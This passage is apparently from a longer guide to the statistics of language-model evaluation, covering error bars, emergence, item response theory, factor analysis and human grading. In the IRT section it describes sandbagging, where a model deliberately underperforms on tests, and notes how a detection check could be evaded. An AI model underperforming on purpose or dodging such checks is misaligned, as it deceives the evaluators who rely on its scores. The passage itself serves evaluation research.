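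The team selected questions that models get wrong, so the 86% doesn't estimate how reliable models are at everyday tasks. There is also no comparable figure for people. They got 90.8% of the final set of original questions right, but each person tried each question only once and didn't try the variants. If their mistakes were random slips, they would answer correctly on all sixteen tries about 21% of the time. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, but it makes "easy for people" a weaker standard than it sounds.

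### The standard error of a score

Even a score based on one try per item depends on luck, because different items would have given a different score. Miller treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items, and asks how far the score is likely to be from the model's average over the whole pool. When each mark is 0 or 1, the standard error, which is the typical size of that distance, is

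SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, from about 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

When a benchmark is built from whatever was available, nobody can say what larger pool its items represent, so the confidence interval is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Some people, such as a company testing a model on the exact forms it will process, care only about the items in the test. Their only uncertainty comes from variation in the model's answers, which they can make as small as they like by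 repeating the test.

For everyone else the error has two parts:

SE² = (variance in difficulty + variance in answers / K) / n

K is the number of tries averaged for each item. In Miller's example, the model's success rates on the items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance in difficulty is 1/12 and the average variance among answers to the same item is 1/6. Averaging two tries per item reduces the total variance by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half, but no number of tries can reduce it by more than two thirds.

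Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the second part of the variance. At that setting the model always gives its most likely answer, so in the same example with true-or-false questions, every success rate above 50% becomes 100% and every one below becomes 0%. The variance in answers disappears, but the variance in difficulty triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as for a single random try, and averaging repeated tries at each question can no longer reduce it. The score can also shift. If the success rates had been spread evenly between one third and 1, their average would have risen from 67% to 75%.

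### Items that come in groups

The formula for the standard error also assumes that the items are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or taking several tasks from one software project. If a model misunderstands a passage, it may miss every question about it. Miller's correction adds a term for each pair of items in the same group:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄))

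The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items that share a group, and x̄ is the overall score. When marks within groups tend to agree, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages. In results from Anthropic's models, correcting for this grouping raised DROP's standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by drawing many small benchmarks from GSM-Symbolic, a large benchmark that turns school word problems into templates and generates variants of each. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score typically varied by 2.7 points between draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. An evaluator who ignored the grouping would have reported equally wide error bars in both cases, and in the second case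 the nominal 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

The size of the problem depends on how similar the items in a group are. In Qiu's samples of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the typical variation in scores rose only from 7.1 points when the tasks were chosen at random to 9.0 when they came from two software projects. Corrections like Miller's also work poorly when there are very few groups, since ten templates give little information about how templates vary. Qiu instead estimates the similarity within groups from earlier results, which worked well for single-try scores on both benchmarks.

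### Comparing two models

Suppose model A gets 80% on 500 items and model B gets 83%. If only the two scores are known, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 2.5 points. The 3-point lead is only 1.2 standard errors, well below the usual threshold of 1.96.

If both models took the same test, an evaluator can compare them item by item. Items that both solve or both fail say nothing about which model is better, so only the disagreements count. Say B alone solves 25 items and A alone solves 10, which again makes 3 points. The paired standard error, with d as the difference between the scores, is

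SE(paired) = √((share of items with disagreement − d²) / n)

or √((35/500 − 0.03²) / 500), about 1.2 points. The same lead is now 2.6 standard errors, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

Thirty-five disagreements would be rather few, as one might see between two versions of the same model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. In this example that is 1.8 points, which corresponds to about 80 disagreements, and the 3-point lead would no longer be significant. Wang also found that, in paired comparisons, variation between a model's answers to the same item usually contributes more than variation between items, so extra tries are worthwhile. On HumanEval's 164 problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points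 to pass the usual significance threshold if the comparison is unpaired. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing and averaging over many tries reduces it to between 2 and 4.

The calculation can also run in the other direction, to find how many items a benchmark needs. Miller's formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

where δ is the gap to detect, ω² measures how much the gap between the models' true success rates varies from item to item, and σ² is the variance in each model's answers. The first bracket sets the error rates, at a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With ω² = 1/9 and no variance in the answers, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 items. That second condition is demanding. If each model's answers have a variance of 1/6 and it gets one try per item, the same formula requires about 3,900.

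Few benchmarks are that large. GPQA Diamond has 198 items, so under Miller's assumptions the smallest detectable gap between two models is 13.2 points with one try per item and 7.5 points with ten. When both models score above 90%, the noise is smaller, but the gaps between them are also smaller.

### When there are fewer than a few hundred items

These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which states that an average of many independent numbers follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied to Miller that tests often have too few items for the theorem to apply. Expert-written tests can have well under a hundred. In their simulations with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and intervals from smaller tests did so less often. If a model gets all 20 items on a test right, for example, p(1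 − p) is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

For a single score they recommend the Wilson interval, an alternative from 1927:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 20 out of 20 this gives 84% to 100%, which is much more sensible. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely gives nearly the same range. The choice of method affects the error bars more than the ranking, since *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proves that ranking models by this Bayesian estimate always gives the same order as their plain averages.

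There is less agreement about how to compare two models on a small test. Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian method that accounts for pairing. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests with 15 to 100 items and found that an older formula by Bonett and Price has fewer false positives and a better worst case. Arawjo and Bowyer's team both warn against the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed marks many times to see how the average varies. It was overconfident nearly everywhere in Arawjo's simulations because, with few marks to resample, it can't represent items that the test did not include.

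All of these methods account only for random variation in which items and answers are sampled. Scores also vary with the prompt, the harness and the grader. This may be why Messing (2026), as cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

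In 2022 Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, where models perform at chance level on a task until they reach a certain size, then score well above chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and some kinds of translation as examples. If new abilities really appear without warning, nobody can predict what the next, larger model will be able to do.

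Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose the task is a multiplication with a ten-digit answer, and the model gets each digit right with probability q, independently of the others. Exact match requires all ten, so the score is q¹⁰. In the table, each larger model is about 10 points better per digit than the one before:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
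|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits correct | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Whole answers correct | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 90.4% |

The first row shows steady progress, while the second appears to show no progress for three models and then a sudden jump. A pass mark has the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of an underlying score that grows with the logarithm of model size. If the benchmark reports only whether that score exceeds a threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at one model size.

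Small tests make the jump look even sharper. Model 1 has a 0.1% chance of getting a whole answer right, so on a 100-item test it scores zero about nine times in ten. Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3 models' arithmetic performance rose smoothly when answers could earn partial credit, and that larger tests revealed small but real abilities in models that had seemed to have none.

The emergence score, used to measure how suddenly performance improves across a large collection of tasks, divides the total rise in performance by a typical step between one model and the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump. The survey also names tasks where changing the metric doesn't remove the discontinuity,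 including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gave a stronger reply by testing the argument on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. The researchers replaced accuracy with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. For the model that gave option B a probability of 0.35, that is 0.40² + 0.65² + 0.15² + 0.10², or about 0.62, where a perfect answer scores 0. Both metrics stayed flat until the model's training loss (its average error at predicting text) fell below a certain level, and then improved, just as accuracy did. The scoring rule therefore can't be the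 whole explanation for these two exams. But because the improvement began at a particular training loss, someone who knows that level might still be able to predict when the ability will appear.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. These measures describe text rather than abilities, so they are weaker evidence about benchmarks. In a different criticism, Lu and colleagues accept that scores improve but attribute the improvement to memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt, according to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025).

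Partial credit isn't always the better choice. Someone who needs the product of two large numbers can't use an answer with nine of its ten digits correct, so for them the jump between models 5 and 6 is a real improvement. A developer trying to forecast the next model's performance would learn much more from the number of correct digits.

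## What tables of scores reveal about the abilities measured

An average gives every item the same weight, so a model that answers only the easy half of a test gets the same score as one that answers only the hard half. Evaluators who keep the full table of results, with a row for each model and a column for each item, can estimate without further testing which items are hard, which ones separate strong models from weak ones, and how many different abilities the test seems to involve.

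### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from research on human testing, places models and items on one scale. Each model has an ability θ. Each item has a difficulty b, the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing, and a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. The two-parameter logistic formula, as *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) applies it to language models, is

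P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose item 1 is easy and discriminates weakly (b = −1, a = 1), while item 2 is harder and discriminates strongly (b = 0.5, a = 3). Two models would have these chances of passing:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (θ = 0) | 73% | 18% |
| Model B (θ = 1) | 88% | 82% |

Suppose two new models take this two-item test, and one passes only item 1 while the other passes only item 2. A model with A's ability is 3.7 times as likely as one with B's to pass only item 1, but half as likely to pass only item 2. Both models score 50%, but the one that passed item 2 is probably better.

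Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so software estimates them together by finding the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the likelihood of any pass or failure.

Multiple-choice tests often get a third parameter, c, for the chance of guessing correctly:

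P(pass) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With four options and c = 0.25, model A's chance of answering item 2 correctly rises from 18% to 39%. But extra parameters don't reliably improve the predictions. *Lost in Benchmarks?* compared versions with one to four parameters and found no consistent pattern.

### Faulty items and shorter tests

If a four-option question has the wrong reference answer, strong models will tend to choose the true answer and fail, while weak models that guess will pass a quarter of the time. The item's discrimination is then negative, which is a good reason for someone to read it. Truong and colleagues used related statistics, based on how results on one item relate to results on the others, to decide which items experts should check. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, the university's account of this work, reports that as many as one in twenty items are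 invalid. The rate was much higher among the first GSM8K items inspected, about 30%, presumably because the statistics had flagged those items as suspicious.

*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) says that a flag from its method doesn't prove an item is faulty. A sound chemistry question can look odd in a test that is mostly physics. The method can also miss faulty items. If every model fails a very hard question, the scores on it show no pattern, so a wrong reference answer could go unnoticed.

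The same parameters can be used to shorten a test. An item gives a²P(1 − P) of information about a model's ability, where P is the model's chance of passing. For model A this is about 1.3 for item 2 and 0.2 for item 1, so item 2 is almost seven times as informative. An adaptive test re-estimates the model's ability after each response and then picks the most informative item left. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the theory to 192 models' results on eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items were enough, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%.

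Ten items can be enough to place a model roughly within a wide range, partly because the short test uses results from all the models that took the full one. Rough placement is also easier than separating two close competitors, which would still take many items, since detecting a 3-point gap can take 969 or more. The earlier results could mislead if different items are difficult for a new model.

An unusual pattern of passes can also suggest that a model is sandbagging, meaning that it deliberately underperforms when it detects a test. Such a model might fail easy items and pass hard ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports a check for such patterns, set so that it wrongly flags 10% of 171 genuine models. The check detects naive sandbagging, but it would miss a model that deliberately failed the hardest items first, because its results would look like those of a weaker model.

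### Factor analysis and BenchMIRT

So far each model has had a single ability. Factor analysis is a way to check whether one is enough. It explains the correlations between tests by a few unobserved quantities, called factors, and treats each score as a weighted sum:

score = l₁F₁ + l₂F₂ + … + error

Each F is a model's level on one factor, and the weights, called loadings, differ from test to test. If there is one factor and the scores are standardised, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, the correlation should be 0.72. If the observed correlation is much higher, the two tests have something else in common, and the analysis may need a second factor. Researchers then name the factors based on which tests load on them, and those names are open to argument.

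Multidimensional item response theory does this for single items. With two abilities, the formula in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) becomes

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)))

so an item can depend strongly on one ability and weakly on the other. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, applies this approach to 100 models that anyone can download. The data cover 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks normally serve as tests of general reasoning and ten as tests of safety. Ai2 didn't tell the software which were which, but two main dimensions emerged that matched this division fairly well. The table gives the strength of the correlation between some of the benchmarks and each dimension, leaving out the sign:

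| Benchmark | Usual purpose | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| GPQA | Reasoning | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety (social bias) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety (dangerous knowledge) | 0.89 | 0.21 |

WMDP tests knowledge of subjects such as biological weapons and gives higher scores to models that know less, so models that reason better score worse on it. Some benchmarks also turned out to measure a mixture of abilities. In WildJailbreak, 250 of the 2,250 prompts are harmless requests that a model should answer, and results on those correlate more with reasoning than with safety.

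BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of the results withheld from it, compared with 70% for a method that uses only a model's average on the benchmark. A tenth of the questions gave nearly the same estimates of each model's abilities. But the plain average was slightly better for ranking models by their expected performance on random new questions. Ai2 warns that anyone who can find the most informative safety questions can remove them, leaving a test that an unsafe model would pass.

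The dimension called "general reasoning" is whatever the six reasoning benchmarks have in common, which could easily include knowledge. GPQA's correlation of 0.81 therefore doesn't settle whether GPQA tests reasoning or recall.

The number of dimensions also depends on which benchmarks go into the table, as Ai2 acknowledges. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used only safety benchmarks and found three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Trying to separate several abilities within a small benchmark usually fails. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) tried to fit two abilities to each of 15 small benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and HumanEval, but for 14 of them the fitting procedure did not converge on stable estimates.

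### Does BBQ measure bias?

Desai and colleagues reached a similar result about BBQ by comparing how dozens of benchmarks rank models. BBQ's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The paper also cites an earlier factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues that linked BBQ with reasoning.

*AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂* (林, 2026), a news report on the study, says that BBQ comes closer to measuring reading comprehension than bias. According to the report, a biased model can recognise a trick question and reply that the text doesn't contain the answer, while an unbiased model that misses the trick is marked as biased. This is plausible, but Desai and colleagues tested BBQ against reasoning benchmarks, not reading ones.

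The data probably couldn't separate knowledge from reasoning. Benchmarks for different capabilities, including these two, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability, and only summarisation was distinct from the others. In a check on single items, giving each model separate abilities for knowledge and reasoning improved predictions by only 0.011, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Giving each model separate abilities for refusal and over-refusal improved them by 0.062.

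BBQ scores correlate more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. If companies that build stronger models also work harder on removing bias, as they may, BBQ would correlate with reasoning even if it measured bias perfectly. But in that case, it should also correlate closely with the other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that they didn't remove the effect of general ability, which may account for much of what all these tests share.

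Some of the agreement between benchmarks also comes from how they are scored. In a comparison of pairs of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared score format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (0.275 against 0.138). A multiple-choice test of refusal, for instance, produced rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of refusal tests scored by a judge model. Two benchmarks can therefore agree without measuring the same ability. *Conclusion*, a textbook chapter from the research group Stanford AIMS, argues that no purely statistical procedure can show that a benchmark measures what it is said to measure.

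### Separating ability from size

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) suspected that the general ability is mostly a stand-in for model size. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks such as tracking shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks share. A curve based on the number of parameters explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

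Kearns's structured capabilities model changes the analysis in two ways. It lets size influence each capability directly, so that

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

where w is estimated from the data. It also replaces the straight line between capability and score with an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing rate and levels off at 100%. With both changes the dominant factor disappears, and the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

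However, Kearns also fitted a version with the curve but without size, and its three largest factors account for 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor almost by itself. Including size improved the fit on two criteria that penalise complexity, but the three main factors still correlated with size. Size also explains only part of the correlation between subtasks. The average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size, so a model that is good for its size on one subtask tends to be good for its size on others.

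Kearns then tested how well the estimated capabilities could predict scores on a subtask left out of the fit, and compared the results with those from principal component analysis, which resembles factor analysis but has no error term for the quirks of individual tests. The structured model's average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for principal component analysis and 3.56 for model size alone. The structured model had a lower error than principal component analysis on 12 of 19 subtasks, but the difference isn't statistically significant, and about 70% of the average improvement comes from a single subtask.

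The sample is also less varied than the number of models suggests, because the leaderboard they come from covers only 64 architectures. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which also fits item response models, excluded fine-tuned and merged models to avoid clusters of near-copies that could skew the results.

### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

If one general ability explains most of the differences between scores, it should be possible to compare models that never took the same test. Say one model took benchmarks X and Y, and another took Y and Z. Results on Y connect the two models, and with enough overlap of this kind every model and benchmark can go on a single line. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, although they had fewer than a fifth of the possible scores. Their formula is the two-parameter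 curve with whole benchmarks in place of items:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The scale's zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, whose slope is fixed at 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so their predicted WinoGrande scores are 83% and 93%. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses the same approach.

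Ho and colleagues compared the scale with separate estimates of the longest tasks each model can complete, where a task's length is the time it takes people. Capability on the scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. The scale is less trustworthy for the newest benchmarks because most models still score near zero on them, which tends to make their estimated difficulty too high.

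A single number also can't show that a model is unusually strong or weak in one area. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, where models repair software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* describes a more worrying case, in which a model called Amber-6.7B became less truthful during training. Its TruthfulQA score fell, but its estimated ability on a scale fitted to all the benchmarks rose, because that scale gave more weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend.

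### When rankings hold up

The ranking of the models may be more trustworthy than their scores. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues this in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, mostly from the history of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated image recognition research in the 2010s. Researchers had reused the same test images for years, and many feared that they had tuned their models to those images.

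Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and gains on the old images went with even larger gains on the new ones. Later researchers built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset of noisy images from the web. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

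Those image models all learned from the same training data, whereas language models learn from different and often secret data. Hardt compares this to an exam for which some students have crammed more than others. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to even out the preparation by giving 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on it. The experiment produced 1,464 newly trained models, but it also helps to explain the patterns in existing tables.

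Kendall's tau measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without the extra training, tau averaged 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs. With it, the average rose to 0.76, or 88% of model pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Uneven preparation thus seems to cause much of the disagreement.

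The experiment covered models of up to 14 billion parameters and mostly multiple-choice tests, so its results may not apply to the largest models or to agents. The results also concern only which model would be best after further training. This is useful to a company that plans to adapt a model, but someone who wants to use one without further training still needs the ordinary scores.

If a mathematics test and a reading test rank models almost identically, their rankings give little evidence of two separate abilities. After the extra training, a single component explained 86% of the variance in scores, up from 70%, and it correlated with the amount of computing originally used to train the models.

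Hardt says that the stable rankings of the ImageNet era do not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks. Adding weak models can change the order at the top. Suppose each model's overall score is the share of rivals it beats, averaged over three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads by 67% to 33%. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but score above A and below B on the third. A still has 67%, since it beats every rival on two tasks and none on the third. B now beats two of its three rivals on the first two tasks and all of them on the third, so it takes the lead with 78%, even though neither A's nor B's answers have changed.

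The order of models can also change on a single benchmark. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM, which shows models worked examples first. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but only 0.25 on four that require freely written answers in an exact form. The comparison involved just three models, so swapping two of them changes the correlation a lot. Still, it is consistent with the *vSkipper* result, where the extraction rule determined whether a modified model looked better or worse than the original. Removing leaked items from a test can also reverse a ranking.

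Most of these reversals fit Hardt's account, because either the models were unevenly prepared for the subject or answer format, or the scores combined tasks on which the models have different strengths. But developers rarely disclose enough about training to show how evenly two models were prepared, so a ranking is most reliable when several benchmarks with different formats agree on it.

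## Human judgement: expert grading and public voting

A program can check the totals in a profit-and-loss statement, but a person has to judge whether a manager could follow the layout. Advice, summaries and most professional documents also need human readers, because many different responses would be acceptable and part of their quality lies in style or usefulness.

### Ways to ask for a judgement

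The grader can give each response an absolute rating, such as a mark out of ten or a judgement that it is good enough. Epoch AI did this by hand when it compared models' work with the standard it expects of its employees. In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. The comparison is blind if the grader doesn't know who or what wrote them. A rubric lists the points a good response should contain. This leaves graders less room to differ, but they may have to mark down a good response that the rubric's author didn't foresee. In an expert panel, several specialists judge the same response. This costs more but shows how much they disagree.

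Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose pairwise comparison for their public voting site because it is hard to get many different people to apply one grading standard. Even the same person's standard can change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured this with 1.26 million votes from the site, where visitors can also vote that both responses are bad. They kept only votes on models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on a given pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But when voters chose a winner, the stronger model's share of those votes showed no trend in 2024.

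Chen and colleagues think the rise happened because people got used to better models. It also appears on easy English prompts and after controls for difficulty, which counts against the explanation that prompts got harder. It appears, too, among votes from the same internet address, which often come from the same voter. The data don't include the text of the prompts, so a subtler change in what people ask remains possible.

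A company that tracks how many users find its model acceptable could therefore see that number fall even though the model hasn't changed. One remedy is to keep some old models in the test and subtract the trend in their ratings. This cut the average drift from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Pairwise comparison avoids most of the problem, but the winner of a comparison may still be useless.

### GDPval: professionals compare the work

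*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used blind comparison to test models on office work. The OpenAI team recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document or other product the professional delivered. In one task, an accountant works out the profit and loss of an autumn music tour (an example used in *Joules-to-GDP*, 2026). The average task takes a professional seven hours.

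For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared models' work with the human version and explained their choices. Each comparison took more than an hour. The team ran every model three times per task and had three people grade each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work at an hour each.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, with graders rating 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's. It did especially well on layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Presentation affected the verdicts, since GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when the team added a general instruction to check its work and formatting. The comparisons also weren't perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name, so a grader could have guessed the source.

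Those results date from 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. *Joules-to-GDP* tested newer systems on the same tasks, but used a judge model instead of professionals. Three judge models agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons, but that doesn't measure how often they would agree with professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their own automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 71% of the time, and they still recommend human graders.

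### How far people agree

Visitors to Chatbot Arena usually spend far less than an hour on a vote. To check the quality of these votes, Chiang and colleagues drew random samples of 160 past battles, as the site calls its comparisons, between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. Graduate students at UC Berkeley then judged the same responses blind. They spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine. These are the results, in percent, with the students as the experts:

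| GPT-4-Turbo against | Voter agrees with expert 1, expert 2 | Experts agree with each other | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate: voters | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate: experts 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8, 77.8 | 89.8 | 81.2 | 89.4, 86.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8, 83.1 | 79.4 | 76.3 | 82.5, 89.4 |

The better-informed graders gave the stronger model a larger lead. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

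They describe the agreement as high, but agreement comes easily when one model wins most battles. Suppose a voter picks GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B 81.2% of the time and an expert does so 89.4% of the time, and neither looks at the responses. They will agree on

0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 ≈ 0.75

or 75% of battles, slightly more than the 72.8% in the table. (Ties, which this calculation ignores, would lower the 75%.) The two experts clearly beat chance on the first set of battles, with 89.8% against 79%, but on the second set they managed only 79.4% against 76%. Researchers often avoid this problem by reporting a kappa, as Bean and colleagues did for their reviewers.

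A single vote is therefore weak evidence, so the site needs a great many. Large numbers cancel out random slips but not mistakes that most voters share. To look for such shared mistakes, Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Graders preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or contained bad grammar. Wu and Aji report that rating each quality separately, including accuracy, significantly improved the models' judgements, especially on accuracy, but not the crowd workers'. The workers may have missed the errors, in which case a separate question about accuracy wouldn't help.

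### When there is no right rating

Graders can disagree without either being mistaken. Chiang and colleagues found that their experts disagreed mostly because the prompt had no single correct answer and either response could reasonably be preferred.

Disagreement among graders complicates the idea of human ratings as a gold standard. GDPval's professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time, and if ties are ignored, two different situations could produce that rate. Every comparison may have a right answer that each professional finds about 82% of the time, which gives an agreement rate of 0.824² + 0.176² ≈ 0.71. Or nobody may be wrong, and every comparison divides the profession 82 to 18. In the first case, adding graders makes the verdict more accurate, and a majority of three is right about 92% of the time. In the second, the majority only shows which taste is more common, and a firm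 whose clients share the minority's taste would choose the wrong model by following it.

Real disagreements are presumably a mixture of mistakes and differences in judgement. Graders can resolve some of them by comparing reasons, because a grader who overlooked a wrong total will usually change the verdict when somebody points it out. If they still disagree, it seems better to report the split than to call the minority's votes errors.

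The same arithmetic shows that an automated grader could agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. A grader that always chose the more common view among professionals would agree with a randomly chosen one 82% of the time. The 5-point gap between OpenAI's grader and its experts therefore understates how much the grader could improve.

### From votes to ratings

Chatbot Arena began as a research project at UC Berkeley, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt and receives responses from two anonymous models. The visitor can continue the conversation or vote for the left response, the right response, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. On 22 November 2026, its main text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes, according to Arena (2026). Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to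 be mostly hobbyists and researchers, so the ratings may not reflect what other groups, such as nurses or accountants, would prefer.

A plain win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each model a strength s:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

This is the same curve as in item response theory, with an opponent in place of an item. Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, then converts them to a scale like the one in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In terms of ratings R,

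P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

On 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520. A 7-point lead means that voters who pick a winner should prefer the leading model about 51% of the time, compared with 64% for a 100-point lead. Claude Opus 5.5, at 1,507, should lose to Gemini 4 Carbon 53% of the time. The tenth-place model had 1,501 points, so all ten were close to even with one another.

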